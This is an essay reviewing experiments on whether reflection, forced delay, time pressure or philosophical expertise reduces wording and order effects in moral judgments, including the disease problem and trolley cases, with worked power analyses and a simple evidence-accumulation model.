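# Whether slowing down, giving reasons or reflecting makes moral judgments less sensitive to wording and order

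## Wording effects, order effects and the idea that more thought reduces them

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same case in different words. An order effect is a change caused by which case a person saw first. Psychologists have found both in moral judgments, mostly with short invented cases in which some people live and others die. Neither wording nor order seems to bear on what anyone ought to do, so some philosophers, including Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, have taken these effects as a reason not to trust moral judgments that rest on no further argument. A natural reply is that people in these experiments answered too fast, and that the effects might shrink if they slowed down, gave reasons or reflected more.

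### The disease problem

The standard example of a framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They told students at two North American universities that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read about lives saved, with the first programme described as "200 people will be saved" and the second as a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about deaths, with the first programme described as "400 people will die" and the second as a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do.

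Saving 200 out of 600 people leaves 400 dead, so both versions offer the same sure programme and the same risky one. Yet 72% of the first group chose the sure programme, compared with only 22% of the second. This difference of 50 percentage points is the frame gap.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky options. On this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root, negative for losses. The "saved" wording sets the reference point at everyone dead. Saving 200 people is then worth about 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so people prefer the sure programme. The "die" wording sets the reference point at everyone alive.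 Losing 400 people is then worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth about −16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The full theory also distorts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains, but the reversal needs neither. Neither version contains an arithmetic error for a careful reader to catch, and the inconsistency appears only when the two are compared.

Researchers dispute whether the two versions mean the same thing. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second, so switching is reasonable. If he is right, there is no particular reason to expect reflection to remove the gap.

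### Switch and Push

Studies of order effects usually use runaway-boxcar cases based on the philosophers' "trolley problem". In Switch, someone can save five people by diverting the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. Drop is like Push except that a lever drops the person onto the track. Most people judge the action in Push to be worse than the one in Switch, but how much worse depends on the order in which they see the cases.

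In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about 1,400 people with graduate degrees to rate such cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push or Drop, which moved it from the good side of the scale to the bad side. Push changed little, averaging 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. As a result, the order also affected how people compared the two cases. Only 24% of those who saw Switch first gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first.

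This asymmetry is typical. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found it in several earlier experiments. In one, by Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when that case came first and 78% when it followed the pushing case, while the share accepting the push was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Wiegmann and colleagues also ran an experiment on 50 people, with three intermediate cases between the push and the switch. Of the 25 people who started with the push, 20 disapproved of it, and only three of those 20 approved of diverting the trolley when they reached the switch case.

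To explain why disapproval carries over but approval does not, Wiegmann and colleagues guess that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but not a permission. Someone who condemns the push may appeal to a principle such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and then realize that using the switch violates it too. They did not test this explanation. Another possible explanation, which they take from other researchers, is that the push arouses an emotion strong enough to keep the verdict from changing.

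Some writers, including Demaree-Cotton (2014) in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, use "framing effect" for both wording and order effects. In one of her examples, people were more willing to approve of throwing the switch when the question was worded in terms of saving the five than in terms of killing the one. But wording and order effects are worth separating, because a person in a wording experiment usually sees only one version and doesn't know that another exists, whereas a person in an order experiment has seen both cases by the end and could, in principle, compare them.

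### How large wording effects usually are

A 50-point gap is larger than typical. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 109 articles reporting 146 experiments on 49,564 people. Valence framing means describing outcomes positively, as lives saved, or negatively, as lives lost; the paper did not cover order effects. It measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of answers within the groups. When each person saw only one wording, the pooled effect was d = 0.50. On a two-way choice with answers near an even split, that is a gap of roughly 20 to 25 points between wordings. The 1981 result converts to a d of about 1.2.

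Even 0.50 is probably too high. When McDonald and colleagues plotted the effects against the precision of the studies, small studies with small effects were missing, and suspiciously many results fell right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. We would expect this if journals rejected null results, or if researchers adjusted their analyses until they found an effect. To correct for it, McDonald and colleagues added 93 imaginary studies to make the plot symmetrical and averaged again. The estimate fell to d = 0.22, or a gap of about 10 points. This correction is rough because it assumes that missing studies explain all of the asymmetry, and the effects also varied a great deal between studies for other reasons. A typical gap of 10 to 25 points seems a fair summary.

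However, the meta-analysis mostly covers the disease problem and its variants. In one comparison, 116 of 243 effect sizes came from the original problem, and another 91 came from variants that changed the number of lives or replaced the disease with another catastrophe. Only about 15% came from other kinds of moral cases. The original problem gave somewhat larger effects than the rest (0.55 against 0.46). Effects did not differ reliably between students and non-students, or between online and in-person experiments.

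Demaree-Cotton reads the gap between groups given different wordings as the share of people whose answer depends on the wording, so that a 22-point gap means a 22% chance that a given person would have answered differently under the other wording. McDonald and colleagues object that a comparison of two different groups cannot support this reading, because it doesn't show how people differ in their susceptibility. The objection is sound, because a gap is the share of people whom the wording would move in the expected direction minus the share it would move in the opposite direction. A 50-point gap could mean that the wording would move 50% of people in the expected direction and none in the opposite one, or 60% and 10%. The gap is therefore only the minimum share of people the wording affects.

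### More thought, less framing?

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, called the optimistic view the "more thought less framing" hypothesis. On this view, wording affects a fast first response, which slower thought can correct. In the disease problem, the word "saved" immediately makes the sure programme attractive, and a reader who stops there gives the answer that the wording favours. A reader who keeps thinking notices that 200 saved means 400 dead, considers the choice in those terms too, and settles on an answer that depends less on the description. If the hypothesis is right, the frame gap should be widest among people who answer quickly and should narrow as they think more.

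The rival view is that a frame shapes how a person represents the problem, so any further thinking starts within that frame. Tversky and Kahneman divide a decision into two phases, in which people first frame the acts and outcomes and then evaluate them, and hold that people are normally unaware of the alternative frames. Someone who has understood "200 people will be saved" as a gain can spend ten minutes on the evaluation and find good reasons to secure a certain gain. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that defenders of this view compare framing effects to visual illusions, which do not go away when one looks for longer. On this view, extra thought should leave the gap between responses to the two wordings roughly unchanged, and might even widen it if people use the time to build a case for their first leaning.

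The two views differ on whether added thought affects the framing phase or only lengthens the evaluation. Both can accept that people who see both wordings may notice the conflict and correct for it, and LeBoeuf and Shafir found that people who enjoy thinking were more consistent across two versions. The two views disagree about people who see only one version and would have to think of the other themselves.

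Reflection might reduce order effects by leading people to ask how Switch differs from Push instead of carrying over their verdict on Push. But if Wiegmann and colleagues' guess about justification is right, reflection could strengthen order effects, because the harder people think about why pushing is wrong, the more likely they are to have formed a general principle by the time they reach Switch.

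### Ways of inducing and measuring reflection

A reflection manipulation is anything an experimenter does to make people think more before they answer. Its results mean something only beside those of a control condition, a group that answers with no instruction about speed or reflection. Researchers have used these methods:

- A forced delay is a fixed wait, often of some seconds, before the person can enter an answer.
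- An instruction to reflect asks people to consider arguments on both sides, or other ways of describing the case.
- Time pressure works from the opposite end, by setting a deadline for some people so that the experimenter can compare them with others who have time to think.
- A justification prompt asks people to state reasons for their answer, in writing or to someone else.
- The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is a set of short puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong, and a high score suggests a habit of checking first answers.
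- Need for cognition is a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking; LeBoeuf and Shafir used 18 statements that people rated from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

The last two measure reflectiveness without changing it. High scorers differ from low scorers in other ways, such as education, so if wording affects high scorers less, that would not show that reflection is the reason.

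Some experiments show each person one version of a case and compare groups (between-subjects), while others show each person both versions (within-subjects). Of the articles McDonald and colleagues collected, 86 used between-subjects designs and 19 used within-subjects designs. Their pooled effect for the within-subjects experiments was 0.67, but they warn against comparing this with the 0.50, because effect sizes for the two designs are calculated using different measures of spread. Order experiments combine the two designs, since everyone sees both cases but the experimenter measures the effect by comparing people who saw them in different orders.

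### What counts as a reduction

Reflection can change people's answers without making them less sensitive to wording. The invented figures below show the share of people who choose the sure programme in a control condition and in two possible results of a reflection manipulation.

| Wording | Control condition | Reflection, result 1 | Reflection, result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 70% | 60% | 55% |
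| Deaths | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| Frame gap | 40 points | 20 points | 40 points |

In result 1, reflection has halved the gap between the two wordings. In result 2, it has lowered support for the sure programme by 15 points under both wordings, so the wording matters exactly as much as before. The quantity to test is the gap in the control condition minus the gap under reflection, which is 20 points in result 1 and zero in result 2. Statisticians call this a test for an interaction, because it measures whether one factor (reflection) changes the size of another's effect (wording).

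Schwitzgebel and Cushman found something close to result 2 with order effects. In their experiment, 54% of people in the control condition gave both boxcar cases the same rating, compared with 39% of those who had to wait and reflect. Reflection clearly affected the ratings, but the order effect showed no sign of shrinking.

A framing effect can exist even if the majority choice stays the same. In a Japanese experiment by Takemura, people who had to justify their answers chose the risky option 54% of the time under the gain wording and 81% under the loss wording. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect because most people chose the risky option both times. LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly disagree, since the 27-point gap is the same size wherever it falls relative to 50%. It is also a mistake to infer that reflection reduced the effect because the gap was significant in the control condition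 but not under reflection. With 50 people in each of the four cells, a gap near the middle of the scale has a standard error (the typical size of its chance fluctuation) of 10 points. A gap of 22 points then passes the usual threshold and one of 16 does not, but the difference between them is 6 points with a standard error of 14, which is no evidence of a reduction.

When reflection pushes answers towards 0% or 100%, the gap between two wordings can shrink in percentage points even if the odds ratio barely changes. For example, if the rates under the two wordings move from 70% and 30% to 90% and 62%, the gap falls from 40 points to 28, but the odds ratio stays almost the same. Analyses based on odds can therefore reach different conclusions from those based on percentage points, and a reduction that appears on only one scale is somewhat suspect.

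### How many people the test needs

Detecting an interaction takes a large sample. The table has four cells, one for each of the two wordings under control and under reflection, with n people in each. When a share is near 50%, its sampling variance is 0.5 × 0.5 / n, or 0.25/n. The change in the wording gap between control and reflection combines four independent shares, so the variances add up to 4 × 0.25/n = 1/n, and the standard error is 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change at the usual 5% significance level, that change must be about 2.8 standard errors, so each cell needs about n = (2.8 / change)² people.

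| True reduction in the frame gap | People per cell | People in all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 196 | 784 |
| 10 points | 784 | 3,136 |
| 5 points | 3,136 | 12,544 |

Showing that a 20-point gap exists between two wordings takes 98 people per wording, or 196 in all. Showing that reflection has reduced the gap by 20 points takes four times as many. Both numbers are somewhat lower when the share of people giving a particular answer is well away from 50%, but showing the reduction still takes far more people than showing the gap.

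Many older studies were far smaller. The average effect in McDonald and colleagues' collection rests on about 178 people. Split over four cells, that is about 45 per cell, enough to detect a reduction of about 42 points, which is larger than a typical gap. LeBoeuf and Shafir had 234 people for the disease problem, split over eight cells because they varied the wording and the justification prompt and also divided people by need for cognition. Ignoring that last division leaves about 58 people per cell and a standard error of 13 points. Their frame gap was 40 points, so for this one problem they could count on detecting a reduction only if it was nearly total, although using seven problems helps. If they had found exactly no change, the 95% confidence interval would have extended about 26 points either way, so reflection could have removed more than half of the gap undetected.

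If the usual frame gap is 20 points, detecting an intervention that halves it takes 784 people per cell. If the usual gap is nearer 10 points, it takes 3,136. Researchers can use fewer people if they give each person several cases, or collect ratings on a scale instead of a two-way choice. They can also pick a case with an unusually large gap, which is one good reason the disease problem appears so often in experiments on reflection.

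## Forced delay with instructions to reflect: the experiment on philosophers and other academics

In their experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman combined a forced delay with an instruction to reflect, and tested both wording and order. They wanted to give reflection a good chance of working, so they recruited academics, many of them philosophers who already knew the cases. About 1,400 people took part, enough to detect a 20-point reduction in a frame gap but not a 10-point one.

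### Participants, instructions and cases

They emailed members of philosophy departments and comparison departments in the United States, and kept only people with a graduate degree. That left 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy (94% had a PhD) and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields (87% had a PhD). The philosophers included 104 professors who specialized in ethics and another 167 who counted it as an area of competence.

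Half of the participants were randomly assigned to the reflection condition. Before the first case, they read instructions to give considered responses and to weigh arguments for and against whatever position first attracted them. They were also to imagine other versions and wordings of the case and consider how they would answer those. After each case they read a similar instruction and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, with no upper limit on their time. The control group read nothing about speed or reflection. The experiment therefore compares reflection with the way these academics normally answer a questionnaire, which may already be fairly careful.

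Asking people to consider other descriptions makes this a better test than a delay alone. If further thinking normally starts within the frame, people may not think to redescribe the case, and these instructions prompted them to do so. The instructions did not tell them how, for example by restating the number saved as a number of deaths.

Everyone first rated two boxcar cases, Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. They then made two choices between a sure programme and a risky one. In a disease problem with 800 lives at stake, the sure programme would save 200 people and the risky one had a one-quarter chance of saving all 800. In the other problem, a nuclear meltdown was expected to kill 600 people, and the risky programme had a one-third chance of saving everyone. Each person saw one problem worded as lives saved and the other as deaths, again in random order. Answers to the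 first problem each person saw provide a standard between-subjects test of wording. Answers to the second show whether having just read the opposite wording matters.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman deliberately kept their scenarios close to the famous trolley cases. A philosopher who reads about a runaway boxcar will probably think of the other cases, and could choose a rating that will still seem right when the next one appears.

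### The wording and order effects survived

People in the reflection condition took much longer, as the median times in seconds show.

| Case | Control condition | Reflection condition |
|---|---|---|
| First boxcar case | 49 | 98 |
| Second boxcar case | 34 | 66 |
| First wording problem | 45 | 77 |
| Second wording problem | 33 | 59 |

Wording had a large effect on the first disease or meltdown problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described as deaths, compared with 32% when they were described as lives saved. Among the other academics, the shares were 83% and 43%. These gaps of 47 and 40 points are well above the typical framing gap and not far below Tversky and Kahneman's original result.

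Order also affected the ratings. It moved the average for Switch from 3.2 to 4.2, and Drop averaged 4.8 when it came first and 4.3 when it came second. People who saw Drop first were more likely to give the two cases the same rating (70%, compared with 46% of those who saw Switch first). In the wording problems, people's answers to the second problem moved towards the answers that others had given to the opposite wording.

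None of these effects was significantly smaller in the reflection condition. For each kind of case, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection changed the effect of wording or order. They also found no sign that reflection helped philosophers in particular.

### What reflection did change

The reflection condition lowered the share of people who rated both boxcar cases the same from 54% to 39%, and it made some verdicts harsher. The regression coefficients imply that reflection raised the average rating of Drop by about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale and that of Push by about 0.3, while it made no significant difference to Switch. The shift for Drop is larger than the half-point produced by the order of the cases, but there is no evidence that reflection made judgments of Drop less dependent on order.

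This makes the null result for the boxcar cases more informative, since we can't attribute it to people ignoring the instructions. I am more cautious about the disease and meltdown problems, where reflection had no significant effect on how often people chose the risky programme.

 The longer response times are the only sign that the instructions did anything there.

### How small a reduction the experiment could have missed

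Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that their analysis had 95% power (a 95% chance of detecting a true effect) for an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.23. That sounds like a very small effect, but the number depends on how they coded the data. Let w be +1 for the "die" wording and −1 for the "saved" wording, and let r be +1 for reflection and −1 for control. The model is then:

log odds of choosing the risky programme = a + b·w + c·r + d·w·r

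Going from "saved" to "die" changes the log odds by 2(b − d) in the control condition and by 2(b + d) in the reflection condition. These changes differ by 4d, but the odds ratio of 1.23 in the paper is e to the power d. The odds ratios for the wording effect in the two conditions therefore differ by a factor of 1.23⁴, or about 2.3.

The main effect of wording is a check on this reading. Its published odds ratio of 2.7 needs only to be squared, which gives about 7.3. If the reading is right, this should fall between the ordinary odds ratios for philosophers (7.9) and for the others (6.4), and it does.

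Suppose that reflection reduces the wording effect by exactly the detectable amount, with an odds ratio of 7.3 as the midpoint. The odds ratio is then about 11.0 in the control condition and 4.8 under reflection. If answers are centred on 50%, the shares choosing the risky programme under the two wordings are 77% and 23% in the control condition, a gap of 54 points, and 69% and 31% under reflection, a gap of 37 or 38. The actual answers leaned towards the risky programme, which makes the gaps about 50 and 34 points. In both cases, reflection reduces the gap by about 16 points, or about a third.

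The paper's figure of 1.23 is for the comparison of philosophers with other academics, so it applies only approximately to reflection. A calculation from the sample sizes gives a similar answer. With 1,378 usable first answers, or about 345 in each of the four cells, the standard error of a change in the gap is just under 5 points. The experiment therefore had 95% power to detect a reduction of about 17 points and 80% power to detect one of about 13 points.

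The same method shows that the experiment was better at testing some effects than others. The chances below are approximate and assume the usual 5% significance level.

| Effect | Overall size | Chance of detecting it if reflection halved the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, first disease or meltdown problem | 42 points | 99% |
| Order, average rating of Switch | 1.0 scale point | 80% |
| Order, share rating both boxcar cases the same | 22 points | 60% |

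Order shifted the average for Push by only 0.3 points, so the experiment would probably have missed even the complete removal of the order effect.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman do not give a confidence interval for reflection's effect on the frame gap. Since the result was not significant, the observed reduction must have been below about 9 points, and the true reduction was probably below about 19. Reflection of this kind almost certainly did not halve the frame gap, but it could have removed a quarter of the gap, and rather more than a quarter of the order effects, without producing a significant result.

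### Whether 15 seconds is enough

The 15-second wait was a minimum, so people who needed longer to reconsider a moral view could take it. The median time on the first boxcar case rose by 49 seconds. Reflection also changed some of the verdicts, so at least some people used the time to think.

It is harder to tell how much they thought. The instructions after each case were more than 100 words long and take perhaps half a minute to read. If the timer was running while people read them, reading and the compulsory wait account for most of the additional 49 seconds. Other experiments also give reason to doubt that short delays make people reflect. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a brief pause with good advice, but not what an hour of thought would do.

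### Philosophers who already knew the cases

The comparison between philosophers and other academics partly addresses this limitation, because people who have taught the trolley problem for years have thought about it for much longer than 15 seconds. The frame gap was 7 points larger among philosophers than among the other academics, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points smaller to about 17 points larger. This is stronger evidence than the null result for reflection, because the interval allows at most a small protective effect of philosophical training on this kind of problem. For the boxcar cases, there was a slight trend towards smaller order effects among philosophers (p = 0.08).

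Someone with a philosophy degree may not know these particular cases, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants what they knew about them. One question covered both the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, and another covered framing effects and loss aversion.

| Philosophers who reported | Trolley problem and Double Effect | Framing effects and loss aversion |
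|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 77% | 62% |
| Expertise | 20% | 13% |
| A stable opinion before the experiment | 40% | 26% |

None of these groups showed significantly smaller effects, and most of the trends were toward larger effects. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two boxcar cases the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. The order effect was three times as large among the ethicists, but there were only 99 of them and the difference between the two groups was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

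These subgroup results are much weaker evidence than the overall comparison. The analyses had 80% power only for odds ratios of 1.3 to 1.5. Raised to the fourth power, these ratios mean that one group's effect had to be roughly three to five times the other's on the odds scale to be detected reliably. An earlier draft, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, gives figures for the subgroup with the strictest criteria, philosophers who claimed both expertise and a stable opinion. Among such experts on loss aversion, 24 of 28 chose the risky programme under the "die" wording, against 8 of 19 under the "saved" wording, a gap of 44 points (confidence interval 18 to 69). These philosophers were clearly susceptible to wording, but there were too few of them to tell whether they were less susceptible than their colleagues.

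### Whether a survey captures expert judgment

The philosopher Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, questions whether experiments like this measure expertise. She criticizes a 2012 experiment on order effects by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, and another experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich. She points out that philosophers have met these cases before, have taught them, and may have published on them. When they see the cases again in a survey, it is sensible for them to report the views they already hold. If they do, the order of the cases won't affect their answers, whether or not philosophical training improves intuitions. Since order did affect many philosophers, Rini thinks we need to explain why they didn't give their familiar answers.

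Rini's explanations include the possibility that some participants were not really experts, and that others reported fleeting reactions rather than what John Rawls called "considered judgments", which are confident and stable over time. She also distinguishes having better intuitions from making better use of them. A philosopher might have the same unstable first reactions as everyone else but discard them before building a theory.

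The later experiment answers part of this objection, because it asked about familiarity and stability and told half the participants to give considered responses. People who said they had a stable opinion were no less affected by order. Someone can hold a stable view that pushing is worse than diverting and still be unsure whether diverting deserves a 3 or a 4, so a shift in ratings need not mean that anyone changed their mind. But this kind of uncertainty less easily explains why order changed whether people rated the two cases the same.

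Other critics argued that an order effect with no lasting impact is unlikely to matter to philosophical practice. On his blog, The Splintered Mind (2015), Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman never claimed a lasting impact. They worry that philosophers' opinions may change from one occasion to the next.

Rini's objection seems to me strongest as a defence of philosophy, where people develop their views over years and answer to critics.

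It is a weaker objection to the finding on reflection, which concerns the answers people give when they are asked to think about a case for a minute.

### Later results on ethicists

A later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), had somewhat more favorable results for experts. It compared moral philosophers with laypeople on five scenarios, each based on a known bias. One was a version of the disease problem. In another, called Focus, a man can make loud noises to divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that he should do this, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others rated a version that mentioned the fisherman being killed instead. Each participant saw all five scenarios in either the positive or the negative version, and nobody was told to reflect.

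Across the five scenarios, wording and similar factors affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but not significantly so. The disease problem produced the largest effect, and the only one that was significant among philosophers on a two-sided test. The wording of Focus also significantly affected laypeople.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, a 2020 preprint of the same study, Wiegmann and Horvath concluded that moral philosophers were less biased than laypeople in two scenarios, Focus and the disease problem. When Schwitzgebel asked whether they had corrected for multiple comparisons, Wiegmann said they had not. He said that only the advantage on the disease problem (p = 0.006) would remain significant after correction, though he expected the one on Focus to replicate.

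Horvath and Wiegmann's result for the disease problem conflicts with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's, in which the wording affected philosophers slightly more than other academics. Schwitzgebel wondered whether chance, the materials or the population explained the difference. One plausible reason is that Horvath and Wiegmann compared ethicists with laypeople, whereas Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with people who were about equally educated. General education or practice at careful reading could give ethicists an advantage over laypeople even if moral expertise contributed nothing. Horvath and Wiegmann's participants also rated their agreement with a claim, whereas Schwitzgebel and Cushman's had to choose a programme.

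Horvath and Wiegmann think that experts may be better protected in some cases, but that only experiments can establish which. Across the studies, moral expertise might reduce some wording effects, but it does not remove the one in the disease problem.

### The "at least" reading

Mandel argues that readers take the numbers in the disease problem as minimums. If so, there is no error for careful thought to correct, and it is unsurprising that the experiment found no effect of reflection.

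Schwitzgebel and Cushman give two replies. One is that experts on framing effects presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, but their frame gap was no smaller. The other is that the second problem each person saw was worded the same as when it came first, so on Mandel's account it should have produced the same pattern of answers. Instead, their draft reports that 60% chose the risky programme under the "die" wording and 56% under the "saved" wording, a gap of only 4 points.

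The reply about experts is the better of the two. A defender of Mandel could say that reading both wordings in quick succession leads people to notice that the numbers are exact, and that this is why the gap disappears. The published paper is also more cautious than the draft here, saying only that we "might" expect the same pattern if Mandel were correct.

Mandel ran a more direct test by adding the word "exactly", with about 38 people in each group. Under the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme when it was described in terms of lives saved and 26% when it was described in terms of deaths. With "exactly" added, the shares were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. But this reduction had a standard error of about 16 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

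Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated Mandel's procedure with about 98 people per cell and reported the results in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada (Joe and Leif, 2013). They found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in the text (p < 0.001). They also failed to replicate Mandel's result using his preferred measure, a continuous rating of preference. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs the problem with "exactly" in his classes every year. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

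Mandel welcomed the replication but disputed parts of it in a longer reply. The results show that a large frame gap remains when the numbers are explicitly exact, so the "at least" reading cannot explain the whole gap. It could still explain a modest part, since with 98 people per cell, the standard error for a change in the gap is about 10 points, too large to rule this out.

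## Time pressure compared with extra time

Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave academics more time than they would normally have taken and found no significant reduction in framing or order effects. In several other experiments, slow thinking seemed to reduce framing effects, but most of these experiments hurried some participants rather than slowing any down. Hurrying could make people more sensitive to wording without extra time making them any less so.

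### What hurrying does

Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, ran three experiments on choices about money. In the first, 195 students at the University of California, Irvine, started each trial with an imaginary sum. For example, a student given $78 could keep part of it for certain or take a gamble, shown as a pie chart, with a 26% chance of keeping it all and a 74% chance of losing it all. The gain wording described the sure option as "Keep $20" and the loss wording as "Lose $58", both of which left the student with $20. The gamble was also worth about $20 on average. Each student made 144 of these choices with no time limit and 144 with a limit of one second.

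Without a time limit, the students gambled 59% of the time under the loss wording and 40% under the gain wording, a frame gap of 19 points. With one second to answer, the shares were 65% and 31%, a gap of 34 points.

The two conditions differed in more than time pressure. The experimenters told unhurried students to maximize their money and showed them their earnings after each choice, but told hurried students only to respond quickly. Guo and colleagues removed this difference in two smaller experiments with real payments, and hurrying still enlarged the gap.

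Diederich, Wyszynski and Ritov (2018), in *Moderators of framing effects in variations of the Asian Disease problem*, applied the method to choices about saving lives. Their students chose between sure and risky programmes against an unusual infection, leukaemia or AIDS. With 80 people affected, for example, the sure option might be "48 will be saved" or "32 will die". Each student completed 480 trials, half with a three-second limit and half with a one-second limit. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, preregistered their predictions and exclusion rules and then repeated the money experiment.

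| Experiment | People analysed | Frame gap with less time | Frame gap with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, first (money) | 195 | 34 points (1 s) | 19 points (no limit) |
| Guo and colleagues, second (money) | 13 | 18 points (1.25 s) | 13 points (no limit) |
| Guo and colleagues, third (money) | 52 | 14 points (1 s) | 4 points (3 s) |
| Diederich and colleagues (diseases) | 43 | 26 points (1 s) | 10 points (3 s) |
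| Roberts and colleagues (money) | 45 | 30 points (1 s) | 12 points (no limit) |

The samples are small, but each person made hundreds of choices under both limits, so these experiments could detect changes that would take thousands of people to detect if each answered once. The disease result is a little less certain than the others. The three-second block always came first, so boredom may have contributed to the larger gap in the one-second block. Diederich and colleagues also report a second set of percentages, which would give gaps of 30 and 12 points.

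Hurried people probably answer at random more often, but that would make the gap between the two wordings smaller, because random answers don't depend on the wording. It seems safe to conclude that a one-second limit enlarges framing effects in this kind of task.

However, none of these experiments tested extra time. In Guo and colleagues' first experiment, people took 0.56 seconds on average when hurried and only 2.1 seconds when they had no time limit.

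### How accumulating evidence could explain it

Diederich and colleagues explain the result with a model that Diederich developed with Trueblood, in which a preference builds up from many small pieces of evidence. An intuitive process that is sensitive to the wording contributes first, and then a deliberative process that compares the outcomes takes over. A short deadline cuts off most of the deliberative process.

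A simplified version shows why time would help. Suppose that a person's preference is a running total that starts at zero, with positive numbers favouring the gamble. The wording immediately moves the total by an amount B, upwards for losses and downwards for gains. Evidence about the outcomes then adds m per second on average. It also adds random fluctuation, which has a standard deviation of σ after one second and σ√t after t seconds. If the person has to answer at time t and gambles whenever the total is positive, then:

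share choosing the gamble = Φ((mt ± B) / (σ√t))

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and the sign in front of B depends on the wording. B stays the same size while the other terms grow, so the wording matters less and less.

Suppose first that m is zero, which is reasonable if the two options are equally good on average. Setting B/σ to 0.33 gives the 34-point gap that Guo and colleagues found at 0.56 seconds. The formula then predicts an 18-point gap at 2.1 seconds, and the actual gap was 19 points.

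This close fit is partly luck. If we set B/σ in the same way for the disease experiment, the formula predicts that the gap falls from 26 points to 17, but it fell to 10. A nonzero m would improve the prediction, because evidence that favours the same option under both wordings makes the gap shrink faster. For example, with B/σ at 0.33 and m/σ at 1, the gap falls from 26 points at 0.56 seconds to 6 points at 2.1 seconds. The students in the disease experiment did have preferences of this kind, since under both wordings they chose the risky programme far more often when it had a 70% chance of success than when it had a 30% chance.

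The prediction assumes that the intuitive process comes first. Diederich and colleagues point out that if the order were reversed, more time would make framing effects larger.

### Hurried people may not look at both options

Roberts and colleagues have a different explanation, based on where people looked. They tracked the eye movements of 40 of their participants. People with one second to answer chose after looking at only one thing in 54% of trials, compared with 12% when they had unlimited time. People who had looked at only one option usually chose it.

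Wording affected which option people looked at first. Under the gain wording, hurried people looked first at the sure option 68% of the time, compared with 58% for unhurried people. Under the loss wording, hurrying made no significant difference. Choices followed the same pattern. The share choosing the gamble under the gain wording fell from 52% without a time limit to 34% with one, but it was 64% in both conditions under the loss wording. Roberts and colleagues think people noticed the shade of grey used for gains in their peripheral vision, looked there first, and accepted the option if it seemed good enough.

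On this account, hurried people choose as they do because they haven't looked at the other option, not because they are giving in to an emotional reaction that deliberation would have corrected. Roberts and colleagues recorded where people looked but did not control it, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right. Gong, Wang and Ma also found that time pressure made people look less often and more briefly and strengthened framing effects, which is compatible with both explanations.

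If a one-second limit makes people more sensitive to wording by stopping them from looking at half of the problem, extra time in a moral survey will help only until they have looked at all of it. More time would not further help someone who has already read both programmes in the disease problem.

### Reasons to expect framing effects to grow with time

Some earlier experiments found the opposite of Guo and colleagues' result. In Svenson and Benson (1993), a 40-second deadline reduced framing effects in both lotteries and the disease problem. Igou and Bless (2007) found a weaker framing effect when people had 35 seconds to answer than when they had 95.

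Igou and Bless explain this by proposing that people with enough time and motivation go beyond the information given. A reader of the disease problem might imagine the 200 survivors or the 400 deaths, depending on the wording. This is close to the view that people frame a problem first and then do all their thinking within that frame.

The accumulation model can also represent this possibility. Suppose wording affects every piece of evidence people consider, rather than giving them a single push at the start. It adds d per second under the loss wording and subtracts d per second under the gain wording. The difference between the two average totals then grows in proportion to t, while the random fluctuation grows only with √t. If nothing else favours either option, the share choosing the gamble is Φ(±d√t/σ), so the gap between the wordings widens the longer people think.

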